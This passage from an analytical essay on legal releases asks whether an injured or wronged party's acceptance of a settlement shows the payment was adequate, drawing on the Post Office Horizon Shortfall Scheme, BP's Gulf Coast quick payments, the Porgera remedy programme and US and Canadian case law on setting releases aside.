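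Average payments are a poor guide to whether rules like these work. Suppose a law makes insurers keep an offer open until people in Joan's position have had a scan. Insurers would stop offering 15,000 dollars, because those with strains would take it and those with spinal damage would sue. They would offer 5,000 instead, which the 95 percent with strains would accept, and courts would award 200,000 to each of the others. The average payment would fall slightly, from 15,000 to 14,750 dollars, yet everyone would now receive exactly what they had lost. A study of average payments would find almost no effect, even though the rule had raised the payment to people with spinal damage from 15,000 to 200,000 dollars.

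A British government fact sheet on the *Civil Liability Act 2018* put the average payment in 2015 for whiplash lasting up to six months at around 1,850 pounds. In 2021, the ban on settling whiplash claims without medical evidence began on the same day as a fixed tariff for the pain and suffering caused by whiplash lasting up to two years, so any change in payments could be due to the tariff, the medical evidence or both.

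The tariff also makes the claimant's acceptance less important. Once a doctor has estimated how long the injury will last, the law sets the sum for pain and suffering, so nobody has to infer it from her willingness to sign. The sum may still be too low for her, since everyone whose injury lasts equally long gets the same amount.

### People who cannot wait

A mandatory waiting period can harm the people it is meant to protect. Vicente Morta took 1,000 dollars for his car and his injuries because he had bills to pay. If a law had made him wait four weeks for the same 1,000 dollars, he would have been worse off.

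For Rosa, who borrows at 25 percent a year, a four-week wait reduces the value of a payment by about 1.7 percent, or roughly 270 dollars on the 15,720 she would accept. That is a small price for the chance to consult a lawyer if she can borrow for another month. If her card is at its limit and her landlord is about to evict her, waiting could cost her more than the whole payment is worth. Waiting until an injury is well understood costs much more. A year's delay, which one of David Spaulding's doctors recommended, would reduce the value of Rosa's payment by a fifth.

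Letting people waive the waiting period would help those who cannot wait. However, an adjuster could then ask for the waiver along with the release, and someone who finds it hard to refuse the release will probably find it hard to refuse the waiver too.

The usual way to relieve financial pressure to sign is an interim payment, an advance that the harmed party receives without signing a release. The payer later deducts it from the final sum. English courts can order one when a defendant has admitted liability, up to a reasonable proportion of the likely award. The harmed party can then pay her bills without having to decide what her claim is worth.

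Suppose Rosa receives 15,000 dollars in advance, which she may keep even if she loses in court. She pays off her credit card and can now afford to wait as long as Helen, who discounts at 5 percent. A court would award her a further 85,000 dollars if she won, so going to court would be worth

$$0.6 \times \frac{85{,}000}{1.05^{3}} - 15{,}000 \approx 29{,}100$$

dollars to her on top of the advance. She would refuse to settle for less than about 44,100 dollars in total, compared with 15,720 before. The advance raises the smallest total she would accept by much more than its own amount of help with the bills might suggest, because she no longer has to give up so much for the sake of speed.

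A payer may not volunteer an advance. On the same figures, an insurer would end up paying about 28,300 dollars more if it gave Rosa an advance than if it made her a single final offer. It may also honestly believe that it owes her nothing, and if a court agrees, it may never recover money she has already spent. Limiting interim payments to cases of admitted liability protects payers from that risk, but it excludes people whose claims are in dispute, who may have the longest wait. It also gives payers a reason not to admit fault.

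A harmed party may also mistake an interim payment for a settlement. Participants in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's experiments often felt bound by terms that contradicted what the seller had told them. Someone who cashes an insurer's cheque might likewise assume she can't claim any more. The payer can reduce that risk by stating in writing that she keeps the rest of her claim.

Even then, the 44,100 dollars that Rosa would accept is less than half of her loss, because her claim is still uncertain and expensive to pursue. An interim payment deals with the urgency, which in Munnis's case came mostly from hospital and doctor's bills. His doctor testified that Benson introduced himself at the bedside by saying he had come only to assure Munnis that the company would pay his expenses and see that he was properly cared for. If Benson had done that and left without a signature, Munnis could have talked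 over the rest of his claim with his father the next day.

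## Compensation schemes whose accepted offers were later reviewed

Munnis's case depended on what he and one adjuster remembered of an hour at a hospital bedside. A scheme that pays thousands of people provides statistics as evidence instead, and the easiest to quote is the acceptance rate, the share of offers that people accept. In Britain, a public inquiry had to decide what an 84 percent acceptance rate showed about payments to postmasters, and it had much other evidence to check the figure against.

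Postmasters run Post Office branches under contract. From about 1999 they kept their accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon computer system, which sometimes showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office insisted that the figures were right, held postmasters liable for the supposed losses and prosecuted some for theft or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) reported that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses.

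About 555 claimants sued the Post Office together, and a judge accepted their main arguments. In May 2020 the Post Office opened the Horizon Shortfall Scheme for other postmasters whose accounts had shown shortfalls. People with convictions and members of the group that sued have separate schemes. The Post Office and the government promised "full and fair" redress.

### How the Post Office made its offers

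The Post Office designed the scheme so that people could claim without a lawyer, and the group that had sued agreed with that aim. The Post Office did not pay for legal help with claims, and very few early claimants had any. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Horizon Shortfall Scheme* explains that claimants could recover consequential losses as well as the shortfalls themselves. These included, for example, the earnings lost when a shop closed because its owner had used the stock money to cover a false shortfall. But the Post Office published no proper guidance on consequential losses until late September 2020, four months after the scheme opened and two months before it was due to close, and many people had already sent in their forms by then.

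A lawyer from Herbert Smith Freehills, acting for the Post Office, assessed each claim. A panel of a senior lawyer, an accountancy expert and a retail expert then recommended a sum. The Post Office paid claims of 8,000 pounds or less without this assessment and without investigating whether there had been a shortfall. A postmaster who refused an offer could ask for a meeting, then a second meeting, then mediation, and then go to a small claims court or to arbitration, depending on the size of the claim.

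Postmasters began accepting the offers in 2021, but their acceptance did not reveal at least one fault. For about three years the payments were subject to income tax, and the initial offers made no allowance for the extra tax due on a lump sum. Someone who had lost 5,000 pounds a year for ten years might have paid tax on it at the basic rate, but receiving 50,000 pounds in a single year could push part of the money into a higher band. The government announced tax-free top-ups in June 2023 and later acknowledged that the original payments had not necessarily restored people to their previous position.

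### An acceptance rate of 84 percent

By 31 July 2024 the Post Office had made 2,895 offers, and postmasters had accepted 2,424 of them, or nearly 84 percent. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Has “Full and Fair Redress” been delivered to Claimants in all schemes?*, Williams noted that people sometimes cited this rate to support the view that a substantial majority of claimants had received full and fair redress, but he concluded that the evidence as a whole did not justify that view.

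A little algebra shows why the rate cannot settle the question alone. Let $q$ be the share of offers that are adequate, $a$ the share of adequate offers that people accept, and $b$ the share of inadequate offers that they accept. The acceptance rate is then

$$A = qa + (1-q)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{A-b}{a-b}$$

The table takes $A$ as 84 percent and assumes that people accept 95 percent of adequate offers.

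| Share of inadequate offers that people accept | Share of all offers that are adequate | Share of accepted offers that are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 94% |
| 60% | 69% | 78% |
| 80% | 27% | 30% |

Someone who knows only the 84 percent figure cannot tell whether nearly all the accepted payments were adequate or fewer than a third were. To choose between the rows, they need to know how likely postmasters were to accept an inadequate offer, which also determines the likelihood ratio for a single acceptance.

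The rate also leaves out everyone still waiting for an offer. The Post Office had received at least 4,087 eligible claims, so only 59 percent of them had settled. The remaining claims tended to be large and difficult. When Williams wrote in 2025, about 1,500 standard and complex cases were unresolved, and postmasters had submitted some 300 of those before the end of November 2020. He took this as a sign that claimants and the Post Office had markedly different ideas of what was full and fair. The rate also gives a settlement of 2,000 pounds the same weight as one of 200,000 pounds.

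### Why postmasters accepted

YouGov's *Horizon Inquiry* (2024) reports a survey of compensation applicants that the inquiry commissioned. Researchers invited 3,476 applicants to take part in July and August 2024, and 1,483 (43 percent) did. Of the 730 who had an outcome, 59 percent were dissatisfied with the amount and 20 percent were satisfied. Yet 87 percent of those with an offer had accepted it in full, and another 5 percent in part.

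The 59 percent covers everyone with an outcome, including those who refused, although Williams gave it as the figure for people who had accepted. The correction is small. Of those with an outcome, 666 had accepted in full or in part. Even if all of the other 64 were dissatisfied, about 55 percent of the 666 must have been dissatisfied too.

YouGov also asked the 666 why they had accepted, and they could give more than one reason.

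| Reason for accepting | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted the process to finish | 51% |
| Process too complex or burdensome | 33% |
| Needed the money | 33% |
| Satisfied with the offer | 15% |

The 15 percent figure may understate how many people were satisfied, since someone content with the amount might have ticked only that she wanted the process over. But the true figure cannot be much above 22 percent, because only about 146 of the 730 were satisfied at all. Among people under 60, 48 percent gave needing money as a reason, compared with 29 percent of older people.

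The survey's respondents may not represent all applicants. The Post Office supplied the contact lists, and YouGov did not weight the answers because it knew too little about the applicants as a whole. Angry people may have been more likely to reply, or worn-out people less likely. The survey's acceptance rate is close to the Post Office's own figure, which suggests that people who refused offers were not over-represented, but the unhappiest accepters could still have been. As a rough test, if the accepters who did not reply were dissatisfied half as often as those who did, about 35 percent of all accepters would be dissatisfied instead of 55 percent, which is still a large share.

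Being dissatisfied is different from being underpaid. A postmaster whom auditors had called a thief might resent an offer that covered all her losses, while another might be happy with a payment that left out losses she didn't know she could claim. The answers are therefore good evidence that most people who accepted were not endorsing the amount, but much weaker evidence of how many offers were too low.

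For that, Williams compared the offers with the claims. These figures also come from people who answered the survey.

| Value the claimant had put on the claim | Offers equal to the claim |
|---|---|
| Under £20,000 | 73% |
| £20,000 to £60,000 | 37% (another 8% were higher) |
| Over £100,000 | 26% |

At the top of the table, a payment that matched the claim may still have been inadequate. Suppose a postmaster claimed a 6,000-pound shortfall in the summer of 2020 without knowing that she could also claim 30,000 pounds of lost earnings. If the Post Office paid the 6,000 pounds, the two sides would appear to agree. Williams called it a matter of conjecture whether such settlements were full and fair. He also allowed that the offers below the claim, at the bottom of the table, may have been correct, since people miscalculate or ask for things they cannot support.

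He still concluded that many claims between 20,000 and 60,000 pounds had probably settled for less than was full and fair, and he could not confirm that most of the settled high-value claims had better outcomes. Part of his evidence came from a Post Office director, Ms Gratton, who told him that in difficult and substantial cases the Post Office and its advisers had too often been needlessly adversarial about first offers, which pushed settlements down. As a director of the organisation paying the compensation, she had little to gain from saying so, so her evidence deserves more weight than a claimant's complaint about the same thing.

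Williams recommended that "full and fair" compensation should mean what a civil court would award, at the top end of the range, with departures where fairness required them. This test does not depend on whether postmasters themselves considered their compensation full. In a Department for Business and Trade statement, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2025), the department and the Post Office set out what they meant by the phrase, and the department's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* confirms that both agreed to his definition.

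### Legal advice and refused offers

Only about 12 percent of the people surveyed had taken legal advice while making their claims. The Post Office would reimburse the cost of advice taken after an offer, but many accepted without it. Some told YouGov that it was too much hassle or that they did not feel able to contest the amount. One said they had been told the amount might be withdrawn if they contested it.

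In a supplementary analysis, YouGov (2025) found that 77 percent of those who had received legal advice were dissatisfied with the amount offered, compared with 56 percent of those who had not. YouGov warned that it had found only a correlation, so the difference doesn't show that advice made people realise their offers were low. People with larger claims were also more likely to have lawyers. Of those who took advice when applying, 21 percent valued their claims above 200,000 pounds and 9 percent below 20,000, compared with 10 and 45 percent of the rest. Offers seldom matched large claims, so claim size could explain much of the gap in satisfaction.

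Offers made after refusals are more informative. Lawyers for the postmasters gave the inquiry examples in which a second offer exceeded the first by more than 100,000 pounds. Williams inferred that in some cases the people who set the first offer had not concentrated on making it full and fair. The lawyers chose these examples, some increases may have followed new evidence, and nobody knows how often a refusal led to a higher offer. But if a postmaster accepts 150,000 pounds when the Post Office would have paid 250,000 after a refusal, her acceptance counts toward the 84 percent in the same way as that of someone who received everything he was owed.

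The Post Office had a reasonable defence. Its progress update, *Horizon Shortfall Scheme*, cited the independent panel, which could consider anything it thought would produce a fair result, and free mediation for people who disputed their offers. Williams accepted that the panels tried to be objective and that the Post Office had never offered less than a panel recommended. The Post Office said that assessors also looked for losses people had failed to claim. In 8 percent of mid-sized claims, the offer was higher than the claimant had asked for, which suggests that assessors sometimes found such losses.

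The Post Office also mentioned interim payments of up to 100 percent of an offer. An advance that large should remove the need to settle just to get cash, but the limit was 10,000 pounds at first and reached 100 percent only in July 2023. Until October 2022, claimants also had to prove ill health or financial hardship. In the 2024 survey, only 14 percent of applicants had asked for an interim payment, and 34 percent did not know they could.

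### The £75,000 fixed sum

In 2024 the government introduced a fixed sum of 75,000 pounds, which eligible postmasters could take instead of having their claims assessed. It also topped up earlier settlements below that amount. About 1,800 people, roughly three quarters of those who had settled, qualified for a top-up.

The top-up depended only on whether the earlier payment was below 75,000 pounds, so it does not show that three quarters of the settlements had been too low. A postmaster who had lost 6,000 pounds and received 6,000 pounds was entitled to another 69,000. Williams thought it very likely that a significant number of people had undervalued their claims. He was also strongly inclined to think that the top-ups had given many people more than their entitlement, and the government thought this was more likely than not. Both could be true, either of different people or of one person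 who had lost 40,000 pounds, settled for 10,000 and then received a further 65,000.

*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) puts top-ups to people who had previously settled at about 120 million pounds. If 1,800 people shared that money, they received about 66,700 pounds each on average. Since the top-ups brought each person's total to 75,000 pounds, the original settlements would have averaged only about 8,300 pounds. That fits Williams's view that many top-ups were windfalls, although a small settlement may also reflect a claim that left out most of the loss.

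The fixed sum also attracted thousands of new claimants, many after the Post Office wrote to encourage them to apply. By April 2025, 4,699 claimants had chosen the fixed sum. Williams found it hard to believe that so many people had lost close to 75,000 pounds without claiming in the previous four years.

This makes for a useful comparison. By 31 July 2026 postmasters had accepted 12,166 of the scheme's 13,283 offers, or about 92 percent, and over 9,300 claimants had received fixed sums. So the acceptance rate was 84 percent when Williams doubted that the larger payments were adequate, and it is only eight points higher now that most of the money has gone out in a flat sum which he thinks overpaid many people. (Some of the remaining 1,023 offers may yet be accepted, which would widen the gap a little.)

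The fixed sum can underpay people too. Claimants had to choose between it and an assessment when they submitted the claim, and could not change their choice later. Williams doubted that anyone whose claim came to 10 or 15 percent more than 75,000 pounds would risk the assessment. For example, a postmaster who has lost 110,000 pounds and expects an assessor to allow about 65 percent of it would expect to get 71,500 pounds, and would have to wait for it. She would sensibly take the 75,000 pounds, which is 35,000 less than she lost.

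The government paid for legal advice on this choice in the other Horizon schemes but not in this one, which Williams called indefensible. He recommended that the government pay for this advice too, and that claimants who chose an assessment be allowed to switch back to the fixed sum within three months of a first offer. He also feared that the rising cost of fixed sums would make officials less generous with the large claims that still needed assessing, though he hoped he was wrong.

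### Appeals by people who had settled

Since October 2025, postmasters who accepted an assessed offer have been able to appeal it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme Appeals process guidance and principles* sets out the process. A lawyer submits the appeal at the government's expense. Officials then reassess the whole case and may make a new offer. If the two sides still disagree, an independent panel can decide, and a retired judge, Lord Carnwath, can review its decision for serious errors.

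An appellant is also guaranteed the "best total offer", which means that if the new figure is lower than the highest offer the Post Office made after a full assessment, she keeps the earlier offer. She can therefore appeal without risking that offer or paying a lawyer, two of the reasons people accept too little. The guarantee does not cover the fixed sum, and people who appeal give up any right to it.

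By 31 July 2026 the government had received 572 registrations and 120 complete appeals. Only 12 of the 120 came from people who had already settled, and one of those people had settled again. Nearly all the other appellants had never accepted an offer.

The 12 does not measure how many people were unhappy with their settlements, because an appeal counts as complete only when the lawyer has sent in all the evidence, for which the guidance allows six months after the Post Office hands over its files. Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of an official letter reports that 88 people from the original group of claimants had moved their settled cases to the appeals process by 31 January 2026. About 620 of the people who had settled by July 2024 received too much to qualify for a top-up, so the 88 may be about one in seven of those with the most reason to appeal.

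Even that is a poor estimate of how many settlements were too low. Most people who settled before the process opened had only until 9 January 2026 to apply. Half of the accepters in the survey had settled because they wanted the process to finish, and they may well decline to start it again, even with a free lawyer. A single case that has settled again is not reliable evidence about the rest, particularly as the government's figures do not include how much more, if anything, the postmaster received.

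At first, people who took the fixed sum of 75,000 pounds could not appeal. Williams was unsure whether they should be able to, because he could not know whether any of them had seriously undervalued their claims. He recommended that the government urgently consider letting them apply for permission to appeal. In May 2026, *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* announced that the government would let them apply. An independent person will decide who may appeal, applicants will have free legal advice, and nobody will risk ending up with less than the fixed sum. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reported that applicants would need only a "short written narrative" explaining why the sum undervalued their claim.

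The short form is easy to complete for someone who knows what she lost. But someone who never learned that she could claim for lost earnings won't know to include them in the narrative until a lawyer asks her the right questions, so the free advice may matter more than the short form.

The review was due to open in November 2026, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (the department had changed its name by then). By 30 September, the Horizon schemes had together paid about £1.73 billion to over 14,000 people. The department also announced that 87 percent of claims had been settled. That figure is a fair measure of progress but, like the 84 percent, doesn't measure whether the payments were enough.

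### Quick payments after the BP oil spill

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in April 2010, BP funded the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran. Late that year, the facility began offering a final "quick payment" to people who had already received one of its emergency payments. Individuals could take $5,000 and businesses $25,000 without further paperwork if they signed a release covering BP and the other companies involved. More than 100,000 claimants took the money.

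Feinberg defended the quick payment by saying that nobody had to accept it. A claimant who thought she had lost more could submit documents and ask for a larger final payment, or take interim payments and wait. The quick payment was for people whose emergency payment had already covered most of their loss, or who could not document any further loss.

A hotel cleaner with 1,000 dollars of outstanding losses would be delighted with 5,000 dollars. A deckhand who had lost 40,000 dollars in cash wages and had no records to prove it would also have reason to accept it, since the alternative was probably nothing. Both would sign, and the facility could not tell from their signatures how different their losses were.

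The US Department of Justice had the accounting firm BDO Consulting independently evaluate the facility, and announced the results in April 2012. The evaluation led to over 64 million dollars in additional payments to about 7,300 claimants whose claims the facility had wrongly refused or underpaid. The facility had paid over 220,000 claimants in total, which might suggest that about 97 percent of the payments were right.

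But the auditors were checking whether the facility had applied its own rules correctly. A quick payment was a flat sum set without estimating the loss, and the facility followed its rules when it paid the deckhand 5,000 dollars. The audit is good evidence about errors in processing claims. To find out whether quick payments were adequate, someone would have had to value the losses of a sample of the people who accepted them.

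### The Porgera remedy programme

Women reported that security guards at the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea had raped them. In 2012 the mine's majority owner, the Canadian company Barrick Gold, set up a programme to compensate women who had suffered sexual violence by mine employees. About 120 women accepted money and other support, and in return signed agreements not to sue the company.

Human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard law schools reviewed the programme in 2015. Many of the women told the clinics that the packages were too small for what had happened to them and that they had accepted because they saw no real alternative. Barrick replied that the packages compared well with what courts in Papua New Guinea awarded, that an independent lawyer had been available to the women, and that the agreements did not stop anyone from making a criminal complaint.

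Barrick's comparison with court awards may well be correct, but it does not address the question the women were raising. A court award is a low standard if hardly anyone in the women's position could bring a case, and perhaps no sum could leave a rape victim as well off as before. The lawyer could explain the agreement to a poor woman in a remote highland district, but could not give her anywhere else to take her claim.

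Eleven other women were able to take their claims elsewhere. With lawyers from the American organisation EarthRights International, they prepared to sue in the United States, and Barrick settled with them in 2015. It then made further payments to the women who had already accepted its packages. The extra money does not prove that the first packages were inadequate, since the company may have wanted only to treat everyone alike. The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much the other women had given up by signing first.

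## When courts set aside a signed release

If a woman at Porgera had signed an agreement not to sue and later decided that her package was too small, she would have had to persuade a judge to undo the agreement before the judge could value her claim. Courts enforce releases unless the person challenging one proves one of a few recognised grounds for setting it aside. Some American states, including Alaska and Idaho, require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

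Giesel (2019), in *A New Look at Contract Mistake Doctrine and Personal Injury Releases*, explains why courts enforce signed releases by default. Adults may make their own bargains, including what a Missouri court called "the freedom to make a bad bargain". Settlements also spare the courts and both sides the cost and strain of a trial, but only if they last. An insurer that might face the same claim again would pay less now, so even harmed parties gain something from being held to what they sign.

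None of this requires a court to judge whether the payment was adequate, and courts usually refuse to. In a 2018 case, Engineered Abrasives had settled a dispute with a competitor for $75,000 and a court order against slander, and had released all claims, known or unknown. It already held a $714,814 judgment against the same competitor in a separate trade secrets case. A federal appeals court decided that the release cancelled that judgment too. The court said that the company's reasons for settling for so little were "outside the scope of a court's inquiry".

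### Lies, threats and pressure

Three of the grounds for undoing a release concern how the other side obtained the signature. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that American courts often follow, defines all three.

A court can set aside a release for misrepresentation if a false statement, either fraudulent or important to the deal, led the other side to agree and that side was justified in relying on it. The deceived party can be the payer. Colin Hayward, an English factory worker, hurt his back in 1998, and his employer's insurer, Zurich, settled with him in 2003 for about 135,000 pounds. Zurich suspected that he was exaggerating but could not prove it, and it settled because it worried that a court might believe him. Two years later his neighbours reported that he had recovered well before the settlement. A judge put his true loss at 14,720 pounds, about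 a ninth of what Zurich had agreed to pay. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court let Zurich undo the deal, even though the insurer had never fully believed him.

A signed release is harder to challenge because the insurer stayed silent than because it lied. Vicente Morta, who settled for 1,000 dollars after a car crash in Guam, argued that the insurer's adjuster had defrauded him by not pointing out that the release covered unknown injuries, but the court found no fraud.

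Duress requires an improper threat that leaves the other person no reasonable alternative. Totem Marine, a shipping company, had billed the pipeline operator Alyeska roughly $260,000 to $300,000. Totem was close to bankruptcy, so it accepted $97,500 and signed a release. In 1978 the Alaska Supreme Court let Totem try to prove that Alyeska had deliberately withheld money it knew it owed.

Few people who settle because they need cash can make the same argument. Open Casebook lists duress among Morta's objections, on the ground that he had bills to pay and could not afford to litigate. But his adjuster only refused to raise an offer, which is not an improper threat unless the insurer knows it owes more. Rosa would accept $15,720 for a $100,000 loss because she is living on a credit card, but she could not undo her release merely by proving she was short of money.

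Undue influence is unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the signer or whom the signer has reason to trust. In a 1966 California case, schoolteacher Donald Odorizzi had just been arrested and had gone about forty hours without sleep when two school officials came to his flat and got him to resign. The court let him challenge the resignation. It listed warning signs such as an unusual time or place, insistence on finishing at once, several persuaders against one person, and no time for advice. William Munnis's hospital-bed release would have shown most of these signs. Morta's adjuster came from the same part of the Philippines as he did, spoke to him in their own languages and helped him fill in the claim form, but the court found no undue influence.

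A court can undo a release on any of these grounds even if the payment was generous.

### Mistakes about the injury

Most injured people who want to escape a release were wrong about how badly they were hurt, not lied to or threatened. Under the Restatement, a person can undo a contract because of a shared mistake if the mistake concerns a basic assumption of the deal, it materially changes what each side gets, and that person does not bear the risk of it. The mistake has to be about the facts at the time of signing, so a wrong prediction does not count.

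A person bears the risk of a mistake if the contract gives it to her, or if she went ahead knowing that she lacked the relevant information, which lawyers call conscious ignorance. In *Wood v. Boynton*, a Wisconsin case from 1885, a woman who needed money took a stone to a shopkeeper. Both of them thought it was probably a topaz, and he bought it for a dollar, but it was a diamond. The court upheld the sale because she had chosen to sell without finding out what the stone was, so the ruling doesn't show that a dollar was an adequate price.

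Giesel thinks nearly everyone who signs an injury release is in the position of the woman with the stone. They know an injury can turn out worse than it looks, and the release's usual wording puts the risk of unknown injuries on them. The mistake is also rarely shared, because the insurer is paying to settle the claim whatever the injury turns out to be. She argues that if courts applied the doctrine as they do to other contracts, attempts to set aside these releases would almost always fail.

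Many courts will still set aside a release that an injured person has signed. New York judges ask whether the signer was mistaken about which injury she had or only about its consequences. In *Mangini v. McClurg* (1969), a woman knew that her hip hurt, but her doctors blamed the pain on a back strain and blood pooled under the skin. The court let her argue that the hip injury itself was unknown when she signed.

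The distinction between an unknown injury and an unknown consequence of a known injury is hard to apply. A Massachusetts worker settled for 4,000 dollars over an injured toe and later lost both legs above the knee. The court found evidence of a separate circulatory problem that nobody had known about, though the loss could look like a consequence of the toe injury. By contrast, a New York woman who had settled a neck strain claim for about 1,050 dollars lost her case after doctors found a herniated disc, because the court thought the disc too close to the injury she knew about. Kentucky's highest court called the distinction one "without a difference" and refuses relief in both situations. The distinction also has little to do with adequacy. By Dobbs's classification, Patty's broken toe is an unknown injury and her gangrene is a consequence of a known one, but the fifty-dollar payment reflected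 neither.

Illinois courts can set aside a release if both sides were mistaken about how serious a known injury was and enforcing the release would be unconscionable given everything that has come out since. In one case, a woman settled for $1,200 after a crash left her with bruises, muscle injuries and about $300 in medical bills. Five months after settling, she was hospitalized with heart failure that her doctor blamed on the crash. She had more than $8,200 in further bills and lost at least $7,200 in wages. In 1980 an appeals court upheld the decision to set aside her release.

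In *Simmons v. Blauw* (1994), a woman settled for $5,082, thinking she had strained her back. She turned out to need surgery costing $15,000 and could not work, so her payment covered about a third of the surgery bill and none of her lost earnings. The court enforced her release, partly because it saw no evidence that the other side had also been mistaken, and partly because it did not find the result unconscionable.

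Judges disagree about what a very small payment shows. Some treat it as a sign that both sides thought the injury was minor, reasoning that nobody who expected a permanent disability would have settled for so little. The court in *Mangini* warned against this inference because people often take small sums when the payer may not be liable at all, and the amount is then not evidence of what they believed about the injury. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the payment is a poor measure of the loss.

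In *Finch v. Carlton* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court allowed a person who discovers a hidden injury after signing to escape the release if she proves that it was not "fairly and knowingly made". Alaska's court has gone further and asks whether the signer actually intended to give up a claim for the disability she later discovered. It considers whether the payer hurried her, whether she had a lawyer, whose medical opinion she relied on, whether fault was in doubt, and how much she received. Giesel objects that the court is partly reviewing the price without calling it that, and she is probably right, since the amount is one of the factors.

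Maryland's highest court rejected all of this in *Bernstein v. Kapneck* (1981). A car crash had injured a child, and about three years later her mother took legal advice and settled for $7,500. The child then developed seizures. The court thought that compassion had led other judges to misuse the doctrine of mistake. The release covered "bodily injuries, known and unknown", and the court enforced it as written.

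The table shows how Patty might fare under each approach.

| Court | Broken toe | Gangrene |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Washington | May undo the release if it was not fairly and knowingly made | Probably enforces it |
| Illinois | May undo it if both sides were mistaken and the result is unconscionable | Same test |
| Alaska | Asks whether she meant to give up a claim for this | Same test |
| Maryland | Enforces it | Enforces it |

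Patty's injury and her fifty dollars are the same in every row. Whether her release holds depends on where Don dropped the brick.

### Morta's release

Two doctors had told Morta that he was fine. About a week after he settled, he began to feel ill and dizzy, then collapsed. He woke in a Honolulu hospital after emergency surgery for a blood clot in his brain. His medical bills were about $11,000.

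Morta's release was less than a page long. According to Open Casebook, it was headed "RELEASE" in letters a quarter of an inch tall and had a warning in capitals to read it before signing. It covered injuries "known and unknown, foreseen and unforeseen". Morta argued that both sides had assumed there were no hidden injuries and that he had not understood what he was signing.

A federal appeals court upheld the release in 1988. According to Giesel, the court found no mistake because Morta had a chance to read the document and have his lawyer explain it. It also refused to look beyond the wording for evidence of what he had meant to give up, reasoning in part that it is "virtually impossible to divine" what people would have thought if they had known something they did not.

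This is a sensible reason for a court to rely on the document, but it also counts heavily against inferring from acceptance that a payment was adequate. If nobody can say what Morta would have accepted had he known about the clot, his acceptance of 1,000 dollars cannot show that 1,000 dollars was enough to compensate him for it.

### Whether injured people need special protection

Giesel sides with Maryland. She argues that people who sign injury releases are no weaker or less intelligent than anyone else, since "everyone gets into car accidents", and that many of them have lawyers and many bargain. She says the documents are short, the exchange is simple, and ordinary people know as well as judges do that a small injury can become a serious one. She also worries that bending the rules on mistake for sympathetic plaintiffs will make those rules less reliable in other disputes.

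One of her examples is a Delaware woman named Hicks, who had neck pain after a crash. The insurer offered $2,000, she asked for $7,000, and after several more rounds they settled for $4,000, seven months after the accident. Two lawyers had advised her to wait at least a year. She later needed surgery for a herniated disc, and the court held her to the release. Hicks seems to have understood the risk. Even so, her demand for $7,000 is probably better evidence of what she thought her claim was worth than her acceptance of $4,000, although people often ask for more than they expect to get.

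Courts that set aside releases have said that the human body is too mysterious for anyone to bargain over safely, that insurers have more experience and money than the people they pay, and that enforcing a cheap release gives the insurer a windfall at the victim's expense. Some borrowed from the old law on sailors, whom judges regarded as reckless and easily cheated. In 1942 the US Supreme Court held that an employer relying on a sailor's release must prove that it took no advantage of him, and that this burden is especially heavy if the payment was too small. A federal judge later proposed treating injured railway workers the same way. Giesel replies, fairly, that this reasoning began with a prejudice about sailors and has little to do with the average driver.

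Her own case has two weak points, though. First, it is much easier to know that a risk exists than to know how large it is. Joan, the cyclist with the sore back, may know that she could have spinal damage. If the chance is 5 percent, her expected loss is 14,750 dollars, but if it is 1 percent, the loss is only 6,950. Joan can't work out which figure to use from common knowledge about sore backs, whereas the insurer has seen thousands of them.

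Second, people who can afford to wait for a diagnosis before signing a release are more likely to do so. People like Morta therefore make up a larger share of early signers than of all people who have accidents.

Giesel suggests a compromise for courts that still want to give injured people more protection. Federal courts already ask whether a worker who gave up a discrimination claim did so knowingly and voluntarily. They look at the worker's education, the time allowed to decide, the clarity of the document and the chance to see a lawyer. They may also compare the payment with what the worker was already owed. Some courts presume the release is valid if the worker consulted a lawyer and the document is clear. Giesel prefers this approach because it examines how the signer came to agree rather than whether the price was fair.

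That may be a good way to decide which releases to enforce, but at one point she also treats acceptance as evidence that the payment was adequate. She writes that a payer who settles is paying "the amount the injured party agrees is sufficient", and asks whether the law should prevent the injured party from judging that amount. Elsewhere she describes the decision more accurately, saying that the injured person weighs what she knows of her injuries, the sum on offer, and the value of having it now without "further haggling, lawsuits, and such". A person who accepts 4,000 dollars to avoid a lawsuit has not thereby agreed that it is sufficient compensation for her neck injury.

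### Unconscionability and the size of the payment

Unconscionability is the doctrine under which courts examine the price. American courts usually require both a defect in how the parties reached the bargain and terms that are far too favourable to one side. Many use a sliding scale, so that more of one makes up for less of the other. The terms still have to be very bad. A Mississippi court described them as so one-sided that "no one in his right mind" would agree to them.

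American courts generally judge unconscionability as of the day of signing, so the doctrine is little help to people with hidden injuries. A Vermont woman who settled for 500 dollars, thinking she had whiplash, could not get her release set aside on this ground because she had a meaningful choice when she signed. Illinois courts can consider later events because they treat unconscionability as part of the law on mistake.

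A Canadian case shows what can succeed. Ms Nery was a passenger when her husband turned left across the path of an oncoming car. About eight months later his insurer's adjuster offered her 8,567.80 Canadian dollars, and she signed a release. McLennan Ross' *The Shield Is Not Bullet Proof*, a law firm's account of *Nery v. Nery* (2012), explains that Alberta then used a four-part test, and that she met every part of it:

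- The settlement was grossly unfair. She proved losses well above the payment, and she had settled before anyone assessed her properly, because a separate insurer had not authorised the tests and treatment that her doctor ordered.
- She had no independent advice. The adjuster's letter suggested a lawyer if she did not understand a cap on compensation for minor injuries, but she testified that he had told her a "government law" prevented her from recovering more than 4,000 dollars.
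- There was an overwhelming imbalance in bargaining power. She had no experience of injury claims and thought the adjuster was there to represent her.
- The adjuster knowingly took advantage of her. He knew that she had little money and would be desperate to settle, and she also had difficulty with English.

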